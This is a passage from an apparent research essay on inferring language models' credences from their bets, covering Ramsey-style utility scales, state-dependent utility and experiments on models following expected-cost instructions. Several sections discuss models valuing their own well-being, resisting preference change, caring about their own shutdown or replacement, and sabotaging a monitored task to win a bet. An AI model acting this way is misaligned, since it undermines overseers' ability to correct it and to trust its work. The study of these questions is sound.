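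Neth mainly criticizes Ramsey for assuming expected-utility maximization, which people often violate. Bradley defends Ramsey on the grounds that measuring beliefs is a different task from justifying a theory of rational choice. Ramsey knew that the theory did not fit all the facts and used it as a helpful approximation. This defense works only where the approximation is good, and the crossed midpoints directly test whether it is. Neth also points out that if researchers derive an agent's credences by assuming that it maximizes expected utility, they cannot then usefully advise it to do so. For the same reason, credences that fit a model's bets are not evidence that it maximizes expected utility, unless they also predict new bets.

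Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, extends the method to agents with their own attitude to risk. In an example there, Alice and Bob both value money linearly and believe that a coin is fair. Alice would pay 50 cents for a bet that pays a dollar on heads, but Bob would pay only 10. Ramsey's last step would give Bob a credence of 0.10 in heads. Neth uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which a bet that pays b if E occurs and a worse outcome w otherwise has the value

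u(w) + r(p(E))·(u(b) − u(w))

The function r turns a credence into a decision weight, and for Bob r(0.5) is 0.1. Ramsey's test for a credence of 1/2 still works for agents like Bob. If Bob doesn't care which side of N carries the better prize, he gives both sides the same weight. Since r always increases with credence, he must also give them the same credence, 1/2 each.

The midpoints do not survive, as the agent that squares chances showed. Neth notes that a condition in Buchak's theory identifies equal differences in utility for such agents. An observer can apply the idea as follows:

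1. Find the amount b for which "b on heads, 0 on tails" is as good as "25 on heads, 4 on tails".
2. Find the amount c for which "c on heads, 0 on tails" is as good as "b on heads, 4 on tails".

In both steps the gain on heads makes up for the same loss on tails, and the better prize is always on heads. Going from 25 to b therefore adds as much utility as going from b to c, whatever weight the agent gives to heads. The square-root agent sets b at 49 points and c at 81. The agent that squares chances sets b at 37 and c at 49, so both steps are 12 points, which shows that its utility is linear.

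Neth measures r with a lottery whose tickets the agent considers equally likely. The observer confirms this by checking that the agent doesn't care which ticket carries the prize. The agent that squares chances values a bet that wins 100 points if one of three chosen tickets out of four is drawn at 56.25 points, so it gives a credence of 0.75 a weight of 0.5625. It values the bet on F at 56.25 points too, so its credence in F is 0.75. This inference still assumes that the agent weights F in the same way as the tickets.

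Neth also describes comparing F directly with the tickets for the same prize. This works even for an agent that distinguishes only between good and bad outcomes. Ramsey's method cannot measure such an agent's credences because no outcome lies between the two. The direct comparison is therefore shorter and safer if a researcher only wants a credence. Ramsey's method is worth the extra work if the researcher also wants the utilities, for example to predict how a model will choose between bets with different prizes.

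### What a measured credence would show about a model

Suppose the procedure worked on a language model, meaning that the crossed midpoints agreed, the credences in E and its negation added up to 1, and the results predicted new bets. On the behaviorist view, this would be enough to attribute credences to the model.

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models usually mean credences in the mentalist sense, as when two students give the same answer but one is surer of it. Credences might best explain what models can do, but Keeling and Street object that learned patterns of language might explain it too. They also consider probes, small networks that predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. These probes do better than chance, but they may detect something that is not a belief or does not come in degrees. Ramsey's procedure could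 show that a model's choices fit graded credences, but not that an internal state with those degrees causes the choices.

Keeling and Street point out that when a method counts a model's answers, the counts depend on the sampling temperature. The procedure avoids this problem for a model that answers with a single token, because the model's indifference point does not depend on the temperature. But they also note that rewording a question changes the model's output probabilities, and rewording could move the midpoints too. A researcher should therefore use the same wording to build the scale and to offer the bets on E, then repeat both steps with other wordings.

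Elliott, in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, treats degrees of belief as implicit attitudes, which can guide an agent even if it cannot introspect them. Elliott prefers to interpret the numbers by how beliefs and desires together produce preferences. On that view, a credence of 0.75 in F means roughly that the agent values the bet on F three quarters of the way from the worse prize to the better one. If the agent reported a different probability, that alone would not discredit the measurement.

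It is unclear whether anyone has carried out the full procedure on a language model. The techniques Keeling and Street examined in 2024 were reported confidence, repeated sampling and output probabilities. None of the experiments described so far built a utility scale from an event the model had treated as equally likely to happen or not. But some contain a first step. If a model gives a stated 50% chance a weight of one half, the certainty equivalent that *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* measured for a 50% chance of 20 tokens is the model's utility midpoint between 0 and 20 tokens. The next step would be to offer the model a coin flip between that midpoint and 20 tokens.

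## When the model cares about the event itself

The methods so far assume that 100 points are worth the same to a model whether or not the event occurs. For people, this assumption often fails. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, describes a woman whose husband is paralyzed and may recover. Money is worth more to her if he recovers, because they can spend it together. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. Her indifference implies a credence of 0.90 in his recovery if a dollar has the same value to her either way, but only 0.10 if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers.

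Economists call utility state-dependent when the value of a prize depends on which event has occurred. A language model's utility may also be state-dependent if the model cares about the event.

### Why more bets do not help

Let s be a state, here either E or not-E. The agent has credence p(s) in each state, and x points have the utility u_s(x) if that state occurs. An option f that pays f(s) points in state s has the expected utility

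EU(f) = Σ p(s)·u_s(f(s))

Now choose any positive number k_s for each state. Multiply each credence by its k_s, and divide by K = Σ k_s·p(s) so that the new credences add up to 1. Then divide the utilities in each state by the same k_s:

q(s) = k_s·p(s)/K and v_s(x) = u_s(x)/k_s

In the new sum each k_s cancels, which leaves

Σ q(s)·v_s(f(s)) = EU(f)/K

K is the same for every option, so an agent with credences q and utilities v ranks all options exactly as the first agent does. No number of bets can distinguish the two agents. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, adds that if the first agent satisfies Savage's conditions for rational choice, so does the second. Satisfying those conditions is therefore no evidence that the inferred credence is right.

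Suppose an agent's credence in E is 0.20 and every prize is worth twice as much to it if E occurs. An observer who ignores this will misread the odds:

apparent odds of E = true odds × (value of the prize if E ÷ its value if not-E)

The true odds are 0.20/0.80, or 1/4, so the apparent odds are 1/2 and the credence looks like 1/3. The agent's matching probabilities, 1/3 for E and 2/3 for not-E, still add up to 1. Ramsey's utility scale also gives 1/3, even if the coin used to construct it is neutral.

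An observer who only wants to predict the agent's next bet on E can use 1/3 and will do well. The error matters when the observer wants to know how likely the agent thinks E is. Tsakas (2022) points out in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* that an investor asks a real estate expert about future prices to guide the investor's own decision, not to predict whether the expert will buy a house.

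If we assume that prizes have a constant value unless there is evidence against it, the credence we infer from an agent's bets depends on which prize we assume to be constant. Baccelli illustrates this with a case modeled on the work of Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane. Suppose a dollar will be worth one euro if E occurs and half a euro otherwise, and an agent is indifferent between a dollar if E and a dollar if not-E. If dollars have a constant value to the agent, its credence in E is 1/2. But the agent is also indifferent between one euro if E and half a euro if not-E, so if euros have a constant value instead, its credence is 1/3.

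### When disliking an event matters

An agent can dislike an event E without that dislike distorting its bets. Suppose its utility for x points is u(x) if E does not occur and u(x) − 1,000 if it does. If the agent can't influence E, the dislike lowers the expected utility of every option by the same amount, 1,000·p(E), so it doesn't affect which option the agent chooses.

The dislike matters if E changes how much another point is worth. Suppose the square-root agent will have 25 points if E occurs and 100 if it doesn't, before any bet. The slope of the square root at w is 1/(2√w), which is 1/10 at 25 points and 1/20 at 100. A small prize is therefore worth twice as much if E occurs, which is the factor of two in the example above. With a credence of 0.20, the agent's matching probability depends on the size of the prize:

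| Prize | Matching probability for E |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.33 |
| 100 points | 0.27 |
| 10,000 points | 0.21 |

A large prize makes the initial difference in wealth less important. Tsakas describes mechanisms from 1999, by Karni and by Jaffray and Karni, in which the elicited probability approaches the true credence as the stakes grow. With people, the payments must be enormous or hypothetical. A researcher can offer a model any number of points for free, but the model may not value a billion points much more than a million. Larger prizes also don't help if E doubles the value of every prize, because the matching probability is then 1/3 at any size.

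If the matching probability changes with the size of the prize, that is still a useful warning. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, describes a Mr. Smith whose wife faces an operation. His utility equals the amount of money he has won if she survives, and the square root of that amount if she dies. His credence in her death is 0.50, and his credence in another event, which can occur only if she survives, is 0.10. For a prize of 100, he would rather bet on the other event, since 0.10·100 is more than 0.50·10. For a prize of 9, he would rather bet on her death, since 0.50·3 is more than 0.10·9.

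When an agent dislikes an event, its bets can make the event look either too likely or too unlikely. The square-root agent is poorer if E occurs and so needs the points more, which makes E look too likely. Baccelli also imagines an election expert who expects a candidate to win but thinks the victory would be such a disaster that no payoff would matter afterwards. The expert's bets therefore make the victory look impossible.

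### Events a language model may care about

A model's own shutdown or replacement resembles the expert's election. If points are worth a tenth as much to a model after its shutdown, a model with a credence of 0.50 in the shutdown bets as if its credence were 0.09. After a disaster, a prize such as money for a charity could be worth more because the need is greater, or less because there is nothing left to buy.

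A more common case is the model's own correctness, which can cause trouble even if the model has no deep attachment to it. Suppose the square-root agent earns 100 points if its answer is right and nothing if it is wrong, and its credence that it is right is 0.80. A researcher then offers it a side bet for 44 points. Winning a bet on being right would raise the agent's utility from 10 to 12, while winning a bet on being wrong would raise it from 0 to about 6.6. The agent's matching probability for being right is therefore only 0.55. A researcher who offers bets on a model's answers should not also reward the model for correct answers.

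*Utility Engineering* provides evidence that models have preferences about states of the world. In its experiments, 23 models chose which of two states they would prefer, drawn from 500 short descriptions such as "You receive a pet parrot". The largest models violated transitivity in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their own preferences, especially strong ones, had reversed.

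These are stated preferences, and some of them may result from fitting a single ranking, since Chawla and colleagues found that several rankings often predict a model's choices better than one. Even taken at face value, they are preferences for whole states, and such preferences need not distort a bet. To find out whether a prize is worth more to the model when it shuts down, a researcher would need utilities for four outcomes: shutdown with and without 100 points, and continued operation with and without them. The difference within each pair would show how much the points add in that case.

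*Utility Engineering* found that a logarithmic curve often describes how models value a quantity of some good, which suggests that distortions are possible. Under such a curve, an event that halves the quantity doubles the value of a small addition. But the models compared the quantities as separate descriptions, so it is unclear whether they would value a prize as an addition to what the world already contains.

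### Do models report higher probabilities for good outcomes?

Caring about an event might also change a model's belief about it. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models about 60 everyday situations, such as an exam. Each model gave the probability of the good outcome in one prompt and the probability of the bad outcome in another. The score is the first answer minus the probability of the good outcome implied by the second, in percentage points. The paper calls a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Fourteen models had average scores between +4.2 and +16.6, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −7.7. When the prompt stated the chance, the models repeated it and scored zero.

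However, the score does not measure optimism. With g for the good outcome's reported probability and b for the bad one's, it is

g − (100 − b) = g + b − 100

Swapping g and b doesn't change the score. A model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure scores −15 and counts as pessimistic. A model that exaggerates the probability of whatever outcome it is asked about would count as optimistic. GPT-5.4 mini, which scored +13.1, gave good outcomes an average probability of about 57% and bad ones about 56%. Cho and Koshiyama describe this as inflation of both.

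The results show that many models' reported probabilities for an event and its negation don't add up to 100%, and that the error differs between models. Among the pairs of models compared, chat training lowered the sum in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs. To test for optimism, a researcher could give a model the same evidence about an event in two versions, one in which the event helps someone and one in which it hurts them, and compare the reported probabilities.

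These numbers also don't show how models would bet, since the models had nothing to win. In a small pilot, Cho and Koshiyama asked seven models how strongly they recommended an action and how strongly they recommended the alternative. For six of the models, the two ratings together fell 13 to 69 points short of 100, so even the direction of the error can change with the question.

If a model is optimistic, its bets should reflect that, because optimism is part of its credence. State-dependent utility, by contrast, makes the bets misrepresent the credence. When a model bets heavily on good outcomes, the bets alone cannot show whether it is optimistic or values prizes more when things go well.

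### Four reasons to refuse a bet

Suppose a model prefers a sure 30 points to a bet that pays 100 points if a certain bridge collapses this year. It may think a collapse is unlikely, or it may value points less if the bridge collapses. It may have learned that betting on people's deaths is wrong. Or it may be able to influence the event. For example, if it inspects the bridge's sensor data, it may avoid a bet that would reward it for doing that job badly. For each reason, the table gives a change to the prompt that should lead the model to take the bet if that is its only reason for refusing.

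| Reason for the refusal | Change that should end it |
|---|---|
| Low credence | State that the chance of collapse is 90% |
| Prize worth less after a collapse | Replace it with a prize that keeps its value |
| Norm against betting on harm | Replace the collapse with an equally likely harmless event |
| Influence over the event | Use a past event whose outcome the model does not know |

These changes can affect more than one reason for refusing at once. A harmless event also removes most grounds for state-dependent utility, so a researcher should check whether the refusal depends on the prize. If points are worth a tenth as much to the model after a collapse, a prize ten times as large should make up for it. A model following a strict norm would refuse at any prize. But a norm may forbid betting on a collapse while allowing a bet against one, and the model would then choose as if it were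 certain the bridge will stand.

A refusal to answer is better evidence of a norm than a choice of the sure points, but it is far from conclusive. Claude Opus 5.5's refusals in the autonomy scenario described earlier depended heavily on the order of the options, and neither a credence nor a settled value for autonomy should depend on that order. Researchers should not infer a probability from such refusals.

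Influence can also distort the bets that a model accepts. Suppose a model's credence that its program will fail a test is 0.20, but it could raise the chance to 0.30 by being careless or lower it to 0.10 by being careful. If it does whatever its bet rewards, its matching probabilities are 0.30 for failure and 0.90 for success. They add up to 1.20, which is a warning sign. A model may have influence without showing such signs, however. *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) finds that an agent with influence over the event need not violate Savage's conditions.

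### Using influence to compare states

In 1961 the economist Jacques Drèze proposed using such influence to measure credences. Suppose the agent from the first example, whose prizes count double if E occurs, also dislikes E. Its utility for x points is 2x − 100 if E occurs and x if it doesn't. We let the agent raise or lower the chance of E slightly without losing any points. The agent will raise the chance if it would be better off with E, and lower it if it would be worse off.

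The model is indifferent to the probability of E when it gets 50 points if E occurs and nothing if it does not. If we raise the payoff for not-E to 100 points, the model is indifferent when the payoff for E is also 100. An extra 50 points if E occurs are therefore worth as much to it as an extra 100 if E does not, so each point is worth twice as much if E occurs. Using this factor of two, we can correct the apparent credence of 1/3 to 0.20.

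Drèze and Rustichini later argued that choices can separate credences from state-dependent utilities only if the agent can influence which state occurs. Baccelli disagrees, arguing that theories other than expected utility are less exposed to the problem and that, under some assumptions, choices reveal credences even without such influence.

Researchers cannot use Drèze's method to find out whether a model believes a theorem, because nobody can influence whether a theorem is true. To use it for an event such as the model's shutdown, they would have to give the model some control over that event, which may be unsafe. A simulated control is safer, but a model might leave it unused because of a rule against interfering, not because it is indifferent to the event.

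### Lotteries over pairs of event and prize

A researcher can instead ask the agent to compare hypothetical situations that specify both the event and the prize, such as "E occurs and you have 100 points". In a lottery over such pairs, the researcher states every chance, so the agent's own credence in E should play no part. For the agent whose prizes count double if E occurs, the steps are:

1. Ask it to suppose that E will occur with a stated chance r. It chooses between 100 points if E and 100 points if not-E. Vary r until it is indifferent, which happens at r = 1/3, because 1/3·2 equals 2/3·1.

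2. Find its matching probability m for E under its own beliefs. This is 1/3.

3. Multiply the odds:

p/(1 − p) = m/(1 − m) × r/(1 − r) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

The credence is 0.20. If the prize had the same value in both states, r would be 1/2 and the correction would change nothing. The method works with any utility curve because the prize is always 100 points. A plain dislike of E cancels out because E has the same chance, r, under both options in the first step.

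Economists reached this solution in stages. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, required an agent's actual preferences to be consistent with its preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states. But *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) found that their system depends on an arbitrary choice of that distribution and does not guarantee a unique credence. A system by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee a unique credence. Its later version, in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), uses two sets of preferences, one over ordinary bets and one over lotteries on pairs of state and prize. Both must satisfy the standard conditions for expected utility, and they must agree within each state.

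That agreement can be tested, but finding it does not confirm the result. Suppose an agent behaves in the hypothetical lotteries as if prizes counted three times as much if E occurs, when the true factor is two. Its choices would still agree within each state, but the inferred credence would be 1/7, or about 0.14, instead of 0.20.

A language model may also fail to set aside its own credence when the researcher states a chance. Suppose it acts on the midpoint, in log-odds, between the stated chance and its credence. In this example, the procedure would then give a credence of 1/3 whatever the model believed. The researcher can check for this by stating a chance for a neutral event that the model considers very unlikely. If the model is indifferent between the two sides at a stated chance well above 1/2, it has not accepted the supposition.

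The more basic doubt is that nobody can pay out these lotteries. A researcher can give a model points, but cannot arrange for a coin toss to decide whether a war breaks out. The model's answers therefore report hypothetical preferences, which raise the same worry about imitation as Bradley's version of Ramsey's method. In the 2015 paper, Baccelli argued that any complete solution has to go beyond choices in this way. For a language model, going beyond choices gives up part of the advantage of using bets.

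### Betting on a related event

Tsakas's own solution uses ordinary bets, but on a second event that the agent cares about only because of the first. Suppose the paralyzed man enters a drug trial, and his wife knows that a random draw gives him either the drug or a placebo, each with a 50% chance. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he received.

The researcher offers her bets that pay only if he recovers, such as "a prize if he recovers and had the drug" against a stated chance of the same prize if he recovers. Money may be worth far more to her in that case, but this affects both options equally. Suppose these bets show that, if he recovers, her credence that he had the drug is 0.80. Bets that pay only if he stays paralyzed give 0.40. Her credence a in his recovery must make these agree with the known chance of 50%:

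0.80a + 0.40(1 − a) = 0.50

This gives a = 0.25, which includes the possible benefit of the drug. Her credence that he had the placebo and recovers is 0.25·0.20 = 0.05. Dividing by the 50% chance of the placebo gives 0.10. Since the placebo has no effect, this is also her credence in his recovery without the trial.

The method needs only two measurements, but they must be precise. If the second were 0.35 or 0.45 instead of 0.40, the final credence would be 0.13 or 0.06. The related event must also be strongly connected to the first, because otherwise the two measurements are nearly equal and the equation cannot determine a.

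If the event is a model's replacement, the related event could be an extra round of testing that a random draw assigns to half of all models. The test results must affect the decision to replace the model, and a model that skips the extra round must face the same chance of replacement as before. The model must also not care about the testing itself once it knows whether it will be replaced. This assumption could be wrong, but it is much easier to defend than assuming that the model does not care about being replaced. Tsakas also suggests using related facts whose frequency is known, such as a gene that half of all men carry, so that researchers can apply the method to questions whose answers are already settled.

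## Instructing or training a model to maximize expected value

A researcher can also assign a loss in points to each outcome and instruct the model to choose the option with the lowest expected loss. If the model adopts those losses, its own risk attitude no longer matters, and the losses at which it switches from one action to the other reveal its credence. The researcher can rule out state-dependent utility by specifying in the prompt that a point counts the same whether or not the event occurs. The method works only if the model follows these instructions, which many models fail to do.

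### The error-cost threshold

Suppose an adviser must decide whether to give a student extra support. Supporting a student who would have stayed anyway is a false alarm and costs c_FP. Failing to support a student who then drops out is a miss and costs c_FN. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the adviser's credence that the student will drop out is p, the expected costs are

support: (1 − p)·c_FP

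no support: p·c_FN

They are equal at the decision threshold

p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a false alarm has a loss of 100 and a miss has a loss of 1,000, the threshold for offering support is 100/1,100, or about 0.091. At a credence of 0.15, offering support has an expected loss of 85 and not offering it has an expected loss of 150, so the adviser should offer support.

An agent that ignores the instruction has a different threshold. The variant of the square-root agent that values a loss of x points at −√x gives its support only when its credence is above 10/(10 + 31.6), or 0.24. At a credence of 0.15 it would withhold support, and an observer who assumed it had obeyed the instruction would infer a credence below 0.091.

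A single decision shows only whether the credence is above or below the threshold. To narrow down the credence, the researcher can raise the cost of a false alarm from 1 to 9 in steps of 1 while keeping the sum of the two costs at 10, which raises the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. An obedient agent with a credence of 0.65 acts at every threshold up to 0.6 and stops acting at 0.7.

### Small models that contradict their own probabilities

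In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested six small models, three sizes each of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. They turned ten rows from each of 20 public datasets into short descriptions about events such as a loan default or a machine failure. Five pairs of costs set the threshold at 0.091, 0.167, 0.500, 0.833 or 0.909. They worded each pair in eight ways, for instance as an intervention, an insurance policy, a bet, or a choice between a flat fee and a contingent one. With two repetitions, this made 16,000 decision prompts, none of which mentioned the threshold.

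The researchers first asked the model for the probability of each event five times, in conversations that mentioned no payoffs, and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, the model saw the same description with the payoffs and gave both a probability and a decision. This design separates two errors. The model may give a different probability when it sees the payoffs, and it may make a decision that contradicts the probability it just gave.

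When the models answered immediately, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. Flipping a coin would contradict it half the time. Larger models did barely better than smaller ones. These contradictions may not all be mistakes, however, because the models were told to minimize expected cost or maximize expected reward in only two of the eight wordings. The other six gave the payoffs but no objective, so a loss-averse model could turn down a favorable bet without making an error.

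When the models reasoned first, contradictions fell sharply for Gemma 4 12B and the two larger Qwen models, to between 5% and 8%, while the smaller models still contradicted themselves 15% to 50% of the time. The reasoning prompt also told the models to compare expected values, so the improvement may come from that instruction as much as from the reasoning.

To find out whether payoffs moved the reported probabilities, Yamin and colleagues had to allow for sampling noise, because at a temperature of 0.7 a model's answers vary anyway. Let σ_D be the spread of a single probability given with a decision, and σ_B the spread of a single probability given without one. If payoffs have no effect, the average gap between one answer of the first kind and the mean of five of the second kind is about

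floor = √(2/π) · √(σ_D² + σ_B²/5)

Independent variations add as squares, so the excess over noise in a measured gap M is √(M² − floor²). For example, if both spreads are 0.10, the noise floor is 0.087, and a measured gap of 0.20 leaves an excess of 0.18.

The actual excess was 0.16 to 0.24 when the models answered immediately and 0.10 to 0.27 when they reasoned or saw worked examples. Reasoning therefore did more to make decisions follow the reported probability than to keep that probability stable.

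If the credence moves this much, the switching point can be misleading even when the model maximizes expected value as instructed. Suppose a model's credence is 0.25 when no stakes are mentioned but rises to 0.45 whenever a miss is the worse error. It then acts at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.4 and stops at 0.5. An observer would see a single switch and infer a credence between 0.4 and 0.5.

### What fine-tuning repairs

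Yamin and colleagues then trained each model to repeat the probability it had given without payoffs and to choose the action that this probability implied. The training aimed for consistency rather than accuracy, since it did not use actual outcomes. Contradictions became rarer, and for most models the improvement was almost as large on subjects left out of the training.

New payoff structures were harder. When the training left out a class of wordings, such as both bets and trades, models that answered immediately still contradicted themselves on 16% to 43% of those wordings. Of the six models trained to reason first, the best three contradicted themselves less than 2% of the time on familiar wordings. But on unseen classes, three of the six did worse than they had with a reasoning prompt alone.

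The reported probabilities followed the opposite pattern. Training for immediate answers reduced the excess movement to between 0.02 and 0.12. It hardly increased with new wordings but doubled or tripled with new subjects. A researcher who trains a model on insurance decisions therefore cannot assume that it will apply the costs correctly in a bet, or that its probabilities will remain stable on a new subject.

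### Counting switches as the threshold rises

Larger models that reason do much better on a similar test. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed models a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome. In separate conversations, they asked for the probability that a new case would have a positive outcome and for decisions about that case at nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. The prompt stated the cost of each type of error and told the model to choose the label with the lower expected cost.

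As the threshold rises, a consistent model switches from the positive to the negative label at most once. Only ten of the 512 possible sequences of nine decisions have this form, so random choices would pass about 2% of the time. The table gives the share of cases that passed.

| Model and reasoning setting | No features | One feature | Three features | Five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
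| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-5.5, none | 85% | 82% | 90% | 84% |
| Llama 4 Scout, on | 100% | 94% | 88% | 56% |
| Qwen 3.6 (35B), none | 71% | 59% | 45% | 45% |

A model that ignored the costs and gave the same answer all nine times would also pass, so the location of the switch matters too. For GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, the switch was close to the probability that the model reported in a separate conversation. The gap was larger for Llama 4 Scout, Qwen 3.6 and GPT-5.5 without reasoning. This comparison makes the weaker models look better than they are, because it leaves out every case in which a model switched back and forth. Since the thresholds are 0.1 apart, the test also cannot detect a difference of a few percentage points.

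### Models that ignore the stakes

Models follow instructions to maximize expected value much less well when they have to decide whether to answer a question. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave one point for a right answer, nothing for declining and a penalty of k points for a wrong answer. Under this scoring, a model should answer only if its probability of being right is above k/(1 + k), which is about 0.99 for a penalty of 100. Models such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini answered almost all questions, including very hard exam questions, at every penalty. Their reported confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, so they had not become surer of their answers. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

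Caution can be just as misleading, because a model can decline many questions without applying the threshold it was given. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told models to answer only if their probability of being correct exceeded a stated threshold. The twelve main test models were training stages of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the prompt also limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", the share of questions they declined rose from 20% to 91%. With that limit in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point.

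Those refusals could mean that the models' credence in nearly every answer was below 0.5. To test whether the models used the threshold at all, Moon told them the probability that an answer was correct. If it is 70%, a model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and decline at 0.9. On a scale where 1 means that a model follows the threshold perfectly and 0 means that the threshold has no effect, the twelve models averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, but raising the threshold increased their refusal rate on the real questions by only about three percentage points. A model can therefore apply a threshold to a stated probability without applying it to its own credence.

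In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told four models to answer a four-option question only if their confidence exceeded a stated percentage. The models' confidence, measured earlier in a separate conversation where they could not decline, strongly predicted which questions they declined. But the models did not switch between declining and answering at the stated threshold. As Moon notes, GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. A model that followed the instruction would have declined none, because its credence in the best of four options cannot be below 25%. The prompt described declining as asking an "oracle" model for advice, which may be attractive at any level of confidence.

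Small changes in wording can also determine whether the instruction works. The prompt used for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 (27B), so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and chose one that led the model to always decline at a threshold of 100%.

### Changing a risk attitude by prompt or by training

Some researchers try to change a model's general attitude to risk instead of giving it costs. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave six small models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, on which 23 to 28 points is average. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 with a neutral prompt, 15.9 when it played a cautious person and 44.6 when it played an aggressive one. All six models' scores moved in the intended directions. But telling a model to play a cautious person doesn't specify a utility function, so it doesn't help an observer convert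 a switching point into a credence.

The same researchers then tried to give models a precise target utility function. Showing models up to 40 example choices in the prompt did not help them imitate the target on new gambles, but direct preference optimization did. This method trains a model to prefer the target's choice over the alternative, and the trained models agreed with the target on 85% to 98% of new gambles. None of the six targets was risk neutral, although Buchanan and Foster's training, described earlier, came close to a risk-neutral target. On a questionnaire about several kinds of risk, the training mainly changed the answers about money.

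A third approach changes the model's internal activity while it runs. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) derives directions in the activations of Gemma-2-9B from the model's choices between gambles, then adds them to push its later choices toward or away from risk. Like training on gambles, this might change the probability the model assigns to an event as well as how it values the payoffs, which is a drawback for measuring credences.

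An explicit goal also affects models' choices less in some scenarios than in others. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, adding "your goal is to maximize X" noticeably changed their choices in some stories, such as one about agricultural policy. But when the prompt said that a low result would cause a bridge to close or a bank to be seized, models stayed cautious under nearly every rewording. This is a reason to use plain points in the experiment, since a model may treat some real-world losses as unacceptable regardless of the instruction.

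### Does the choice only repeat the report?

A model that reasons can follow an instruction to maximize expected value by writing down a probability and multiplying it by the payoffs. Suppose it writes "about 0.70" whenever someone asks how likely E is. It will then switch at a threshold of 0.70 under every wording, matching its reported probability. But if a credence of 0.60 guides its behavior when nobody asks it to calculate, the experiment will not detect it. The bets only reproduce the reported probability, so the doubts that Keeling and Street raise about reported confidence apply to them as well.

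Training a model to act on its probabilities can work much better when the probability is already in the conversation. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to report accurate probabilities and then to act on them. They measured how far the expected loss from its decisions exceeded the minimum, as a share of the largest possible loss. On a weather-forecasting task, the training reduced this excess by 12 percentage points when the model had just written its probability, but by less than one point when it decided in a separate conversation.

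The usual reply is to ask for the probability and the decisions in separate conversations, and to vary the stakes and the wording. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 in separate conversations and varied the stakes, but used only one wording. The table shows how often the model's decisions agreed with its reported probability.

| What the model saw when deciding | No reasoning | Medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
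| The evidence, in a separate conversation | 87.0% | 98.4% |
| The evidence and its own earlier report | 89.9% | 99.8% |
| Only its reported probability | 87.7% | 100% |

With reasoning, agreement barely fell when the report was absent, so the model wasn't just copying a number from earlier in the conversation. It may have worked out the same number again, which is easy in this task because the probability is a frequency in a table. Without reasoning, agreement was 87%, but even a model that ignored the costs and always picked the more likely label would agree about 77% of the time, if its reported probabilities were correct.

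Separate conversations are therefore more useful for exposing a mismatch than for confirming a credence. If the decisions regularly disagree with the report, and the model has shown that it can apply the costs, the model is not basing its decisions on the probability it reports. If they agree, one probability predicts both, but it may not predict what the model does when it isn't told to calculate. Forecasting questions are a harder test because the model has no table to count from, and Pal and colleagues found frequent disagreement on them.

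Varying the stakes and the wording can reveal that a model's probability changes with the payoffs, or that the model misreads one kind of bet. But a model that writes down 0.70 every time will pass all of these tests.

Requiring an immediate answer prevents written arithmetic. In an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o could output only a few tokens, and its choices still tracked the confidence they had measured separately. In a version of the experiment without a stated threshold, they also changed Gemma 3's internal activity along a direction that separates high from low confidence, which reduced the share of questions it declined from 66.5% to 7.0%. This suggests that an internal state, rather than a written number, can drive such choices. However, the researchers had derived the direction partly from how strongly the model favored declining, so changing activity along it could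 affect that preference directly.

Models follow the instruction less well when they must answer immediately, without reasoning. GPT-5.5 without reasoning failed the single-switch test in 10% to 18% of cases. With the models tested so far, a researcher usually has to choose between having the model follow the instruction well and having it decide without a written calculation.

Training can make a model's decisions reflect the evidence better than its reported probabilities do. When Sun and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B only for good decisions on the weather task, the excess cost fell by 18 percentage points, but only two of those points came from better reported probabilities. The model may have a more accurate credence that it doesn't report, or it may have learned a rule that leads straight from the evidence to the action.

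The researcher can also find the model's matching probability, which is the lottery chance at which the model is indifferent between winning a prize if E happens and winning the same prize from the lottery. Because the prizes are equal, the model doesn't have to multiply probabilities by payoffs. If the report and the instructed switching point are both 0.70 but the matching probability is 0.60, the switching point probably just reproduces the report. A dislike of unstated chances could also lower the matching probability, so the researcher should measure it for not-E as well.

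### A sample instruction and a test of obedience

The following prompt states the values without asking for a probability or mentioning a threshold:

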